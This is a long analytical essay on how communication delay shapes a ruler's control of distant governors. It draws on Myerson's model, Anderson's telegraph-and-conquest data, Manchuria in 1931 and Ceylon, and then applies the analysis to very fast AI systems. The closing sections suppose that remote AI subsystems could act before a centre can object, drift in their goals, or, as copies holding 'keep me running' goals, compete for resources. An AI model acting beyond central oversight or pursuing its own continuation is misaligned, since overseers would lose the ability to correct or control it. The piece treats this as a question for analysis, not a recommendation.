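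A ruler whose governors trust him can defer more of their pay, which eventually makes them hard to remove. In the example, a new governor faces a trial after his first crisis. A governor with a credit of 120 could go through five crises in quick succession and lose only credit, and he would face a trial after the sixth. The ruler has reason to accept this because every replacement starts with a credit of 70. If a candidate can pay only 20 for the office, each dismissal costs the ruler the remaining 50.

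Myerson finds that in the long run the ruler may face an entrenched aristocracy whose members rarely lose office and to whom he owes a great deal. A higher *H* lowers the ruler's expected cost when he first appoints a governor, but leaves him with larger debts later. If corruption does little damage, forgiving the losses of governors with low credit can even be efficient. An entrenched aristocracy may therefore have grown out of a sensible way to control its members, even if it looks like a failure of control.

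The model applies less well to very distant governors. Myerson assumes that the ruler hears of a crisis soon after the governor does, and can call him to court for a brief visit during which he cannot rebel. Neither was possible for a viceroy in Lima. A slow summons would give a governor time to raise troops, which could increase the value of rebellion. If that value rose from 60 to 115, his credit would have to start at 125, more than he could trust the ruler to owe. Slow news would also let crises accumulate before the ruler heard of them. A governor who knew of two such crises would expect to lose 20, so his credit would have to be at least 80 to keep him loyal.

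Myerson describes other arrangements that may suit long distances better. If a governor stays in one province too long, people there may forget that his authority comes from the ruler, and he can become an independent local ruler. Regular transfers remind them of the ruler's authority, and should lower *D* in the model. But a governor who expects to move has little reason to care about investments that take decades to pay off, and his successors' actions would affect any reward tied to the province's later performance. Myerson thinks a prosperous state therefore also needs local landowners who stay in the province and can appeal against the governor. In Spanish America, their towns could appeal to the audiencia, whose judges worked as a group and could watch each other without waiting for Madrid.

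### Governors who change or conspire

In these models a governor's aims stay the same throughout his term. A real governor could marry into a local family, acquire land or come to share the colonists' opinions. In the garrison model, let *b* also drift at random, with a variance of *g* for each month he has been in office. After *N* months, his expected squared error is *b*² + *gN*, so the ruler should let him decide only while

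*b*² + *gN* < *sL*

With *s* = 1, *b* = 2, *L* = 16 and *g* = 0.25, this holds for the first 48 months. After that, the ruler would do better to send orders, even though each is based on sixteen-month-old news. This is a reason for fixed terms that is unrelated to theft. The best term length depends on how fast a governor changes, which a distant ruler could not easily measure.

Deferred pay is a weaker safeguard against this kind of change. It works only while the governor wants the promised reward, and he may come to want something else that the ruler cannot offer, such as his province's independence. Iturbide went south to defeat a rebel leader and allied with him instead, although personal ambition may explain this just as well as a change of mind.

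Myerson also gives a single governor a fixed payoff from rebellion, so his formulas leave out conspiracies. Vespasian's rebellion would have been much less likely to succeed without Mucianus and the Syrian legions. Suppose that rebellion is worth 60 to each of two governors acting alone, but 90 to each if they act together. The ruler must then keep each governor's credit at 100 or more, instead of 70. The governors would have to trust him to honor credits totaling 200 rather than 140, and each would have to consider how likely the other was to join a rebellion.

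A governor can trust the ruler's promises only if other officials would hear of a broken one. They would hear of it through letters between provinces, which governors could also use to plan a revolt. Slow mail makes such a conspiracy harder to organise. A ruler might go further and forbid governors to write to each other, but this would also keep them from learning of broken promises.

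## Did the telegraph end the independence of governors?

The telegraph is a rare historical case in which the delay shortened and little else changed. Governors were as far from the capital as before and had the same soldiers and ambitions, but a message that used to take weeks now took hours. In *Communicating Empire*, a study of British government in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), Fletcher (2012) puts a letter to London at about a month and a telegram at about four hours. For a local problem that would change within a month, *R* therefore fell from about 2 to about 0.01.

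If delay was the main source of governors' independence, the telegraph should have ended most of it. Unauthorised conquest seems to have become much rarer where there was a telegraph. But the telegraph could not stop officers willing to disobey an order they had received, and it may have changed everyday colonial government less than historians used to think.

### Conquest with and without a telegraph

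The best evidence on conquest is the dataset behind Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*. Anderson found 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure and meant to keep it. He could determine whether the acquisition was authorised in 251 of them. He counted it as authorised if the head of government or a minister such as the foreign, defence or colonial minister had approved it in advance. To count it as unauthorised, he normally required a primary source or at least two secondary sources showing that none of them had. Of the 251 acquisitions, 55 (22%) were unauthorised.

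He then checked whether each territory had a station on the world telegraph network when the great power took it. Anderson gives the totals and two of the four counts below, and the other two follow by subtraction:

| | Telegraph station | No telegraph station |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the capital | 121 | 75 |
| Unauthorised | 10 | 45 |
| All acquisitions | 131 | 120 |
| Unauthorised share | 8% | 38% |

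The 30-point gap could have other causes. Telegraph lines spread over time and reached some nearby places before distant ones. Anderson therefore ran a regression that controlled for the year, the distance from the capital and whether the acquisition was part of a wider war. It also controlled for geopolitical risk, whether the territory changed hands through diplomacy or force, and the great power's institutions and strength.

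An acquisition was about 23 percentage points less likely to be unauthorised if the territory had a telegraph (coefficient −0.234, standard error 0.074, 95% confidence interval about 9 to 38 points). Anderson writes "23 percent less likely", which understates the difference. A 23 per cent fall from 38% would leave about 29%, but a 23-point fall leaves 15%. The result held when he used a different statistical model and when he controlled for each great power and each region in turn.

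The unauthorised acquisitions were further from the capital on average, at about 7,000 km against 5,500 km for the ordered ones, but distance had no detectable effect in the same regression once the other factors were included. This suggests that slow messages, rather than distance itself, gave officers their freedom. The estimate is not very precise, however. Judging by its rounded standard error, an extra 5,000 km could have raised or lowered the chance that an acquisition was unauthorised by up to about 10 percentage points.

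The regression also uses one distance coefficient for all territories. If delay is the cause, distance should matter where messages travelled by ship or horse and hardly at all where they went by telegraph, so an average over both groups could hide an effect in one. Estimating the effect of distance separately for each group would test the role of delay better than either result alone.

### What the count leaves out

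The dataset includes only acquisitions that succeeded, so it omits cases where an officer seized territory and his government gave it back, as Russia did with the Ili valley. Anderson left out such failures because many ended quietly and are hard to find in the records. One that he describes elsewhere in *Inadvertent Expansion* happened well within reach of the telegraph. In September 1919 mutinous Italian soldiers led by the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio occupied Fiume, a port on the Adriatic about 120 km from Italy's pre-war border. The Italian government had hoped to get the city by negotiation, and it gave up the claim in 1920 because its wartime allies would not accept the seizure.

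If there were many cases like Fiume, the 8% understates how often officers with a telegraph acted alone. The telegraph may also have helped governments reject a seizure before the officer finished it. That would still be a form of control, but it would not mean officers had become more obedient.

The unauthorised share of conquests can also fall when the number of unauthorised conquests does not. Suppose officers seize ten territories without orders in each of two periods, while their governments order 16 conquests in the first and 115 in the second. The unauthorised share falls from 38% to 8%, although the officers have behaved as before. Ordered conquests did become more common in the late nineteenth-century rush for colonies and again in the world wars, when more of the world had a telegraph.

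Anderson's list of the 55 cases makes it possible to count them by date:

| Period | Unauthorised acquisitions |
|---|---|
| 1816–49 | 14 |
| 1850–69 | 12 |
| 1870–89 | 16 |
| 1890–1913 | 6 |
| 1914–18 | 6 |
| 1919–2014 | 1 |

The number of seizures by officers did not fall until after 1890. According to Müller and Tworek's *‘The telegraph and the bank’*, the telegraph connected Europe to almost every commercial centre by the late 1870s. But most of the places that officers seized in the next decade were not commercial centres and had no telegraph station. The timing therefore fits an effect of the telegraph, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that by 1900 there was less land left that an officer could take without attacking another great power. To separate the two, one would need to know how many officers could have seized land each year, with and without a telegraph, and how many did.

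The telegraph could also turn an unauthorised conquest into an ordered one without changing much else. An officer who would once have marched and then reported could now ask first. If a minister wired back his approval, Anderson would rightly count the conquest as ordered, even though the officer had thought of it, planned it and supplied all the information. The minister's new chance to refuse mattered, but he might seldom have used it.

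Some of the 23 points could also come from differences between places that had telegraph stations and places that did not. Müller and Tworek find that until the 1890s submarine cables mostly followed existing trade, because private companies laid them for profit. Later, states and firms laid many cables to open new markets or for strategic reasons. A port with enough trade to justify a cable probably also had merchants, consuls and newspapers that could report what an officer was doing, and it may have interested ministers enough for them to make plans of their own. Anderson controls for the size and power of the state that took the land, but not for the commercial importance of the land itself.

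Anderson may also have misjudged who ordered some of the acquisitions, but this is a smaller worry. Anderson lists the attack on Tashkent as unauthorised, for example, while Morrison argues that St Petersburg at least tacitly approved it. But Anderson would have to be wrong about 36 of the 45 unauthorised acquisitions in territories without a telegraph for the unauthorised share there to fall from 38% to 8%, the share in territories with one.

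Of the 120 acquisitions in places without a telegraph station, 75 were ordered, so a government with slow mail could still plan a conquest and send someone to carry it out. The notes to *Inadvertent Expansion* list the ten unauthorised acquisitions in places that had a station. Six were German colonies that British, French or Japanese forces took during the First World War. Anderson suggests that the confusion of war may have played a part. The invaders also could make little use of a German station until they captured it, so their communications may have been slower than the data imply. Three of the others were in Malaya, North Borneo and eastern Morocco. The tenth was Manchuria, where the Japanese government used the telegraph to tell its officers to stop.

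### Manchuria, 1931–32

Japan had controlled a small territory and a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, since 1905. The Kwantung Army, with about 10,400 men, guarded both. Two of its staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted Japan to take all of Manchuria, which had 30 million people and a Chinese army of about 250,000. Ishiwara expected a great war with the United States and thought Japan would need the region's resources. Japan's prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, and his foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, wanted to settle disputes with China by negotiation.

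The plotters began planning in 1929, but *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts how their plans leaked. On 4 September 1931 a telegram warned the Foreign Ministry that young officers were plotting to attack the Chinese army, and a week later the emperor questioned the war minister about discipline. On 15 September Japan's consul general in Mukden, Manchuria's main city, telegraphed that the Japanese army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions. Before the telegraph, a viceroy's superiors would seldom have had so much warning so soon.

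That day the War Ministry sent General Tatekawa to Manchuria to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters in Tokyo cabled the plotters that Tatekawa was coming and advised them to strike first. The cable reached them before Tatekawa, who travelled for up to three days. They had planned to act on 27 September but moved the date to the 18th, when he was due to arrive. Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he was soon too drunk to interfere.

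At 10:20 that night an officer of the Kwantung Army set off an explosion on the army's own railway, and the plotters blamed Chinese soldiers. Within four hours they had asked the Japanese army in Korea for reinforcements, which began to mobilise at once. Fast messages helped officers in Manchuria, Korea and Tokyo to work together without their government in 1931, whereas in AD 69 slow messages had helped keep Roman armies in different provinces from combining.

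The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to keep the conflict from spreading. The war minister passed the order on at six in the evening, less than twenty hours after the explosion. By then the army had taken Mukden and Changchun, at the northern end of the railway. The order came too late for those two cities, where *R* was about 1. But the army took 140 days to conquer all of Manchuria, so *R* for the whole conquest was below 0.01. The government had time to repeat its orders, and did so many times. On 23 September it told the army to stay out of the north. In mid-November the army marched north anyway and took Tsitsihar.

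The orders did have some effect. The army also wanted Harbin in September, and tried to create unrest there as an excuse for sending troops. The cabinet refused, and the army did not take the city until February, when a more aggressive government was in office. If the refusal had traveled as slowly as Napier's mail, the army might well have taken Harbin before it arrived.

Wakatsuki's main difficulty was that he had little power over the army. The constitution put it under the emperor rather than the cabinet, and by tradition field officers decided for themselves how to conduct operations. The army had to approve the war minister, whose resignation could bring down the government. The minister was also more sympathetic to the officers than the rest of the cabinet was, though he passed on the cabinet's orders. The day after the explosion, Wakatsuki told a court official, "I am quite powerless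 to restrain the military."

Ministers had reason to fear for their lives as well as their posts. The previous prime minister died in 1931 of complications after an ultranationalist shot him in November 1930. A secret society of army officers attempted coups in March and October 1931, and the October plan included killing Wakatsuki and Shidehara. In October, rumours also reached Tokyo that the Kwantung Army might secede. Ishiwara is believed to have warned Tokyo by telegraph that the army would have to separate itself from the empire if the government kept interfering.

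Fast messages did not give Tokyo independent information either, because the Kwantung Army was the main source of news from Manchuria. The consulates there had few staff and often had to rely on what the army told them, and the railway's managers shared the army's views. The consul general's warning shows that an outsider could sometimes get the truth to Tokyo. But receiving reports within the hour does not make them more complete if most of them come from people with the same interest.

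Quick news also made the conquest politically harder to reverse as it went on. Newspapers praised the army, which held regular briefings and broadcast patriotic songs, so the public was celebrating victories while the cabinet was still trying to stop the advance. The danger of a wider war was lower than ministers had feared. The Chinese commander told his troops not to resist, the Soviet Union stayed out, and the other powers did little. Wakatsuki's cabinet fell in December, and his party lost its majority in the February election.

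His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was more willing to expand but still wanted to restore discipline. In a letter of February 1932, he worried that officers would make a habit of acting together and expecting approval afterwards. Manchukuo, a Japanese puppet state under the army's control, was proclaimed on 1 March, and young officers murdered Inukai in May. Ishiwara received a medal and early promotion, and Itagaki later became war minister. The two men had faced almost no chance of being punished, and a faster telegraph could not have changed that while the government feared its own army.

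### Did London take control of Ceylon?

Conquest was rare, and most governors spent their time on budgets, appointments and roads. Many historians have thought that the telegraph transformed this work too. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, writes that Britain introduced telegraphs in its colonies to tighten control over its subjects. The British in India used their new lines to suppress the uprising of 1857 and then hurried to lay cables from England. Because the lines within India came first, they initially helped British officials there control the people they ruled, rather than helping London control those officials.

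Fletcher objects that Headrick inferred a change in control from the speed of the telegraph alone in his earlier books. If a governor could get an answer within a day, London could in principle approve his acts in advance instead of judging them afterwards. Whether it did so depended on how officials used the cable, so Fletcher read the telegrams and letters that Ceylon's governors and the Colonial Office exchanged in the second half of the nineteenth century.

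The governor sent his first telegram to London on 10 December 1865. He asked permission to spend some of the colony's surplus of about £154,000, because the working season would soon close and asking by letter would have brought the answer too late. The telegram took six days, and the service improved after a cable through the Red Sea opened in 1870. By then officials were using telegrams regularly. In May 1873, for example, the governor wired a proposal for payments to discharged riflemen a week before a bill on the subject was due to pass.

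Yet letters outnumbered telegrams by thousands. Officials still treated letters as authoritative and often used them to repeat what they had already telegraphed. Fletcher concludes that the telegraph added to the older system of correspondence but did not transform it.

Price was a small part of the reason. Two telegrams of 1868 cost about £11 and £21, far more than a letter, but the colony's treasury paid. The usual length of telegrams was a greater obstacle. Ceylon's standard format from 1862 allowed 20 words, and officials could exceed it but seldom did so by much. Longer texts could be sent, and a 1,317-word speech by the Prince of Wales went to Ceylon in 29 telegrams. But sending a long text used up much of the time that the telegraph was supposed to save. In 1858 Ceylon's superintendent of telegraphs complained about a 623-word news bulletin sent from the port of Galle to Colombo. It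 was ready about six hours after the steamer had anchored, while the post took only nine hours.

Short messages could be hard to understand. Clerks misspelled or dropped words, and several people handled each message. A telegram also lacked the signature and formal courtesies that the Colonial Office used to recognise an official letter. More seriously, 20 words left no room for evidence, so a minister could learn what the governor wanted and perhaps one reason for it, but could not examine the case. Because the governor chose which fact to send, brevity made selective reporting easier, even for an honest man.

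The riots in Colombo in March 1883 show how this worked. Catholics attacked a Buddhist procession on Sunday the 25th, and there was more trouble on Monday. The governor telegraphed London on Wednesday, when the town was quiet. He reported that the military had been called in, gave the number of arrests and blamed false stories that Buddhists had insulted Christian symbols. A letter of 2 April explained the temple ceremony behind the procession and the jealousy between the two groups. London had the news about a month sooner than it would have by mail, but the governor had still acted before reporting, as the rules allowed in an emergency. A telegram took four hours, so *R* was low enough for him to have consulted London on Sunday night, but an official 5,000 miles away could have told him little about how to calm a crowd.

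Governors could also use the telegraph to restrain London. In February 1876 the governor asked the Secretary of State by telegram not to appoint an auditor until a letter with his views had arrived. Before the telegraph, the Secretary of State might have made the appointment while the letter was still at sea.

Fletcher's study is a useful correction, but counting letters is a poor way to measure control. One telegram forbidding a war would matter more than a hundred letters about roads. Many original telegrams from the 1880s onwards have also disappeared from the archives, including two about the Colombo riots. And a governor may behave differently because he can consult London quickly, even if he rarely does. Once the telegraph arrived, he could no longer justify acting alone by saying that there had been no time to ask, and a count of messages would not show this change. Hill's salary records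 do not settle whether governors lost their independence, since London may never have used pay to control them.

Ceylon was also an island, so its governor had no land frontier across which to send an army. Anderson's results and Fletcher's can therefore both be right. A minister could approve or forbid a conquest in a few words, and a wrong decision might bring a war. Most colonial business had low stakes and involved much local detail, so ministers had less reason to interfere and needed more information to do it well.

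Habit may partly explain why letters persisted for so long. Hamill (2010), who uses the telegraph link to India as one of two case studies, argues that a new means of communication at first mainly increases contact between people who already deal with each other, and that new practices take longer to develop. But Fletcher's evidence runs to 1900, about thirty-five years after the governor's first telegram to London, so any such change in Ceylon was slow.

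### The part of the lag that remained

The telegraph made messages travel faster, but ministers still needed time to deliberate. If a letter took a month each way and the Colonial Office in London needed two weeks to decide, a telegram cut the governor's wait from about ten and a half weeks to a little over two, almost all of which was the time the office took to decide.

Cheaper questions could then make that office slower. Suppose that it can settle 20 questions a week on average, and that questions arrive at random and vary in difficulty. In the standard model of a queue, the average time from arrival to answer is

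*W*<sub>q</sub> = 1 / (20 − *a*)

weeks, where *a* is the number that arrive each week. With 15 a week, an answer takes about a day and a half. With 19 it takes a week, and with 19.8 it takes five weeks. If more than 20 arrive, the queue keeps growing. A ruler who tells his governors to ask about everything can therefore lose in the office much of the time that he has saved on the journey.

A superior can hire more clerks, but they can only prepare the decisions he insists on making himself. He can also let governors settle small matters alone, which gives back some of the independence that the telegraph was supposed to remove. The Colonial Office already left routine business such as fines and marriage licences to the governor of Ceylon. Its practice of keeping telegrams short and sending the details by mail may also have protected it from too many questions, though Fletcher does not give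 this as the reason. The governor still had to ask about some minor matters. On 1 January 1889, he telegraphed the Secretary of State, who was responsible for dozens of colonies, to ask for 28 days' leave because his wife was seriously ill.

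## How large is light-speed delay for a very fast AI?

A telegram from Ceylon to London took about four hours in the late nineteenth century. An optical fibre could carry the same message in about 0.04 seconds, which no human governor would notice. But an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do as much thinking in that time as a person does in 11 hours. Relative to its speed of thought, the AI would face a longer delay than a governor with a telegraph did.

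*Subjective delay* is the physical delay measured in the AI's own thinking time:

subjective delay = (distance ÷ signal speed) × speed-up factor

For a round trip, the distance includes the return path. The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human the AI thinks. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that a simulated human brain could read a book in a few seconds at a factor of ten thousand, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a factor of a million. Nobody has built such a mind, so the factors below are assumptions rather than forecasts.

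Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), gives the speed of signals in optical fibre as about 70% of the speed of light, or roughly 200,000 km a second. Radio and lasers in space reach about 300,000 km a second. Round trips then take at least this long:

| Round trip | Speed-up 1 | One thousand | One million | One billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth, by fibre | 0.2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
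| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days | 81 years |
| Mars, nearest to furthest | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days | 12 to 85 years | 12,000 to 85,000 years |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years | 8.5 billion years |

Real delays on Earth are longer because cables do not follow the shortest route and the equipment along them takes time to pass signals on.

The garrison example used a round trip of sixteen months. An AI sped up a million times would do sixteen months of thinking in 42 seconds, so two parts of it would have to be about 6.3 million km apart, sixteen times the distance to the Moon, to face the same delay. At a speed-up of a billion, 4,200 km of fibre would be enough, about the width of the United States.

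The formula covers the journey but not the time the centre takes to decide. Faster thinking would shorten deliberation, but deliberation could still account for most of the delay. If the centre needed two subjective weeks to decide, as the Colonial Office might have, the decision would take 1.2 seconds at a speed-up of a million, which is six times the round trip to the far side of the Earth.

### Delay between today's data centres

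AI developers already have to plan around the speed of light. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls it a key bottleneck in connecting the chips that train and run AI models, and describes packing the chips as densely as possible. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company's new data centres have two storeys partly to shorten the distances inside them.

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work as one system. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles apart. A round trip by fibre would take at least 11 milliseconds. For an AI running a million times faster than a human, that would be equivalent to about three hours. For one running a billion times faster, it would be about four months, which is the low end of Thomas Paine's estimate of the wait for an answer from London.

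Today's systems are far below those speeds. Suppose a chatbot writes 75 words a second. In 11 milliseconds it would write less than one word. A person speaks about two and a half words a second, so by this crude measure the chatbot's speed-up would be about 30. A signal to the far side of the Earth and back would then take six subjective seconds. However, writing speed is a poor guide to thinking speed, and an AI that isn't modelled on a brain may have no single speed-up factor. It might be thousands of times faster than a person at one task and slower at another.

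Delay matters more in training, when a developer adjusts a model by running it on large amounts of data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one developer coordinating computers at many sites, in contrast to xAI's Grok 3, which used one. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates to the model. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates a training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but Epoch AI expects developers to build much larger single sites first.

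For such a network, the amount of data a connection can carry may matter more than the travel time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes low capacity as the bigger obstacle to training over the ordinary internet, where a consumer can typically upload about 60 megabits a second. At that rate, sending one full update of a 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take more than seven hours, while light would need at most a tenth of a second to reach the other end.

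Small delays can still add up, because training consists of many steps that have to happen in order. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that accumulated delays would cap a training run at between 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>32</sup> arithmetic operations on the equipment of the time. That is 15 to 500 times the size of the runs it considered feasible by 2030, which were about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. It expected developers to run short of electric power first.

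### Why fast computation has to be compact

A computer works in cycles, and two parts can contribute to the same cycle only if a signal can pass between them before it ends. If a cycle lasts *t* seconds and light travels at *c*, the parts must be closer together than *c* × *t*, so a machine with shorter cycles has to be smaller. In Sandberg's examples, light travels about a foot in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and 300 nanometres, much less than the width of a hair, in a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond).

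Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with a ratio:

*S* = length ÷ (signal speed × cycle time)

*S* is the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a nerve cell's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so *S* is about 1. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span 30,000 km before delays forced it to slow down, because the brain as a whole takes a tenth of a second or more to act. By the same reasoning, the limit would be 30 metres for a mind running a million times faster and 3 centimetres for one running a billion times faster.

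An Earth-sized AI could therefore keep all its parts synchronized only by running slowly. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a planet-sized system could complete at most about 25 cycles a second. If each part also had to receive a reply within the cycle, the limit would be half that. With faster cycles, what one part does in one cycle cannot affect a distant part until a later cycle. A processor with nanosecond cycles completes 200 million of them before it receives a reply from the far side of the Earth.

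Large systems are still possible despite light-speed delay. The internet has the same problem and works because most of its computers don't need to stay synchronised at every cycle. Sandberg suggests a hierarchy in which each small group of processors stays synchronised internally, while the groups exchange messages more slowly. The brain works a little like this, with lower levels handling most perception and movement quickly and slower levels stepping in when needed. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have more such layers, with the highest ones very slow, and still act as one mind. This resembles a governor settling routine business while a ruler sets general policy.

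Heat is another reason for a large system to run slowly. Sandberg considers a sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface. At a power density close to that of current chips, the sphere would melt if its radius exceeded 29 centimetres. A more efficient design could reach 470 metres. Slowing that design to about 3% of full speed would cut the heat per unit of volume by a factor of a thousand and allow a radius of 470 km. The larger machine would do about 30 million times as many calculations, but a signal would take about 30 times as many cycles to cross it. Pumping coolant through the machine would relax these limits. A designer might therefore choose a large, slow system to maximise computation or a small one to make decisions quickly.

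### Comparisons with the age of letters

Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlements, thinks delay would break up a society of very fast minds. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he imagines people who have uploaded their brains to computers and run them a million times faster. He assumes they would want replies within two subjective seconds, so they would have to live within 300 metres of each other, in communities of up to about 28 million. He expects these communities to become separate cultures, and mentions that the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed.

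The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Henson On Ems* that people shared common cultures when messages took weeks, and that many cultures survive now that everyone can talk almost instantly. He adds that the size of cities has depended more on how far people can travel in an hour than on the speed of messages. Rome is also a weak precedent for Henson, because it governed Egypt for hundreds of years even though a letter to Alexandria and its answer took about two months in the first century.

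It takes a much longer delay to make government difficult than to make conversation awkward. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calculates that simulated people running a thousand times faster than humans would have to be within 15 km of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. Any farther apart, they would notice the lag, as people do on a bad telephone line. But a message to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to them to take only 3.3 minutes, so a ruler could answer a governor there far sooner than the government in Victorian London could by telegraph.

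Around 2011, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, made a more detailed comparison with history. He divided the communication delay by the length of the brain's fastest cycle, about a thousandth of a second. For early societies, whose messengers took months, he put the ratio above 10<sup>9</sup>. New ideas and habits arose in one place faster than they could spread to others, so languages and cultures drifted apart. For the modern world, with delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds, the ratio is about 10<sup>2</sup>, and he thought cultures were converging again.

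Speeding up thought reverses the trend. For minds a million times faster than a human's, Cannell put the ratio across the Earth at about 10<sup>8</sup> and compared this to the age before the telegraph, including the Roman Empire. For minds a billion times faster, he put it near 10<sup>11</sup> and compared it to prehistory. He doubted that a single global authority, or even a weaker world government or modern markets, could survive at that speed.

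The first comparison exaggerates the delay. For a human, a ratio of 10<sup>8</sup> means a delay of about a day. Sending a letter between Rome and Alexandria and getting an answer took two months, which gives a ratio of about 5 × 10<sup>9</sup>, about fifty times larger. A mind a million times faster than a human's, with parts all over the Earth, would be more like a small kingdom whose couriers need a day or two to reach its borders.

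Cannell wrote that light would travel 300 centimetres in a subjective second at a billion-fold speedup, but the correct figure is 30. His conclusion still holds, because he rightly estimated that messages would take years to cross the internet. The round trip of 6.3 subjective years is somewhat longer than the three to five years between Manila and Madrid. Spain kept the Philippines for more than three centuries, so a common authority is still possible with a delay of this size, but the centre could not control in detail any matter that changes within a few subjective years.

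Cannell also pointed out that the faster a mind thinks, the less data a connection carries per subjective second. He put the combined capacity of the transatlantic cables at about 8 terabits a second. At that rate, sending a mind of 10<sup>14</sup> bytes would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years at a billion-fold speed-up. If a centre wanted to inspect a distant part or replace it with a fresh copy, this might be a bigger problem than the travel time of a short order.

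### Waiting and running slower

One objection to Cannell's argument is that an AI need not be impatient. Six years is a large part of a governor's career, and he may die before an answer comes. An AI that doesn't age or get bored could wait six subjective years without losing anything it cares about. If its goals depended on a result elsewhere, it would have no reason to give up on that result just because it could think a lot while waiting.

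A very fast AI could also think more slowly while it waited for a reply. A subsystem running at human speed would experience the round trip to the far side of the Earth as 0.2 seconds, and one that paused would not experience it at all. Hanson expects simulated people to change speed temporarily, and estimates that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, so slowing down would save money. He also argues that running a million times faster should cost about a million times more, which few might be able to afford. He makes this point against Henson, who expected people to run their minds as fast as possible because intelligence is attractive.

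But if a rival, or another part of the same system, keeps acting at full speed while an AI waits for an answer, the situation will have changed by the time the answer arrives. Competition may also discourage waiting. Sandberg notes that where the fastest participant takes most of the gains, it can be rational to pay for more speed than would otherwise be worthwhile. A centre might prevent such a race by limiting the speed of all its parts, much as a regulator can impose delays on a stock market.

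### How fast do local events move?

Converting the lag *L* and the time of local change *T* to the AI's subjective time multiplies both by the speed-up factor, so their ratio *R* stays the same. If a concrete foundation takes a day to set, an AI supervising it from the far side of the Earth has time for more than 400,000 exchanges, however long each one seems to the AI. Faster thought increases *R* only if it makes local events happen sooner.

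Suppose that a change on the spot needs *h* seconds of thinking at human speed and *m* seconds of physical work, such as moving goods or building a wall. With a speed-up factor of *A*, it takes

*T* = *m* + *h*/*A*

If the change needs no physical work, *T* shrinks in proportion to the speed-up. Otherwise *T* can't be less than *m*, so *R* can't be more than *L*/*m*. The table gives *R* for a change that needs a day of human thought, with and without an hour of physical work. The lag is 0.2 seconds for the far side of the Earth and 45 minutes for Mars at its furthest.

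| Where and what | Speed-up 1 | One thousand | One million | One billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth, thought only | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| Far side of the Earth, with physical work | 0.000002 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| Mars, thought only | 0.03 | 31 | 31,000 | 31 million |
| Mars, with physical work | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For an AI sped up a billion times, the far side of the Earth is 6.3 subjective years away, whatever the task. The centre could still easily direct a building project there, but a distant part of the AI could finish changing a plan or rewriting a program long before the centre could object. Subjective delay alone is therefore a misleading measure of that part's freedom. The centre also needs to know which decisions depend on slow physical events and which depend only on thought.

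*R* can be large even when nobody experiences the delay. Sandberg describes how automated share trading sped up from delays of seconds around 2000 to less than 10 milliseconds by 2010. For a supervisor on the far side of the Earth, *R* for a single trade would be 20 or more, although a simple trading program has no subjective time. Exchanges deal with this with automatic rules that halt trading when prices or volumes cross a set limit. These rules act on the spot, but they can miss dangers their designers did not foresee.

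Running an AI faster also doesn't make information about the outside world arrive faster. The faster a camera takes pictures, the less light it collects for each one, until random variation obscures the image. Sandberg concludes that slow evidence, rather than slow computation, may limit how quickly a fast system can make good decisions. If an army needs a week to reach the frontier, a governor thinking a million times faster than a human would wait 19,000 subjective years to see it arrive.

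## Would separated parts of an AI behave like distant governors?

A distant governor had time to act before his ruler could answer, and his family, debts and career gave him his own reasons to do so. A distant subsystem of a very fast AI could also have time to act, but it might not have such reasons, because a designer could leave most of them out.

| Feature of a governor's position | Where it came from | Would a remote subsystem share it? |
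|---|---|---|
| Private interests from the start | Human nature, low pay, the sale of posts | Only if its goals refer to itself or its own region |
| Better local information | Delay | Yes |
| Control of local force and resources | The ruler's choice, under pressure from delay | As far as the centre allows |
| Late inspection | Delay, and a lack of trustworthy inspectors nearby | Not if an inspector travels with it |
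| Late punishment | Delay, and politics at the centre | Yes, but it may not fear punishment |
| Change while in office | Local ties and new opinions | Possibly, through learning |

### Interests and information

A man who had bought the governorship of a province in Peru needed to recover what he had paid, and a trading agent in India had reason to get rich quickly because he might soon die of fever. Slow communication did not create these motives. A subsystem that started as an exact copy of the centre would have no creditors or relatives, and it would have the same goals as the centre.

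Copies of an AI can have opposed interests even when their goals are worded identically. If the goal is "keep me running", "me" means a different machine in each copy, so two copies that are short of power will compete for it. The goal "keep the network running" means the same thing in every copy. Philosophers call goals like "keep me running" *agent-relative*, and people have many of them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that copies of one human brain could therefore come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. In the garrison model, *b* is the gap between what a governor and his ruler want, and for these copies it would be above zero from the first day.

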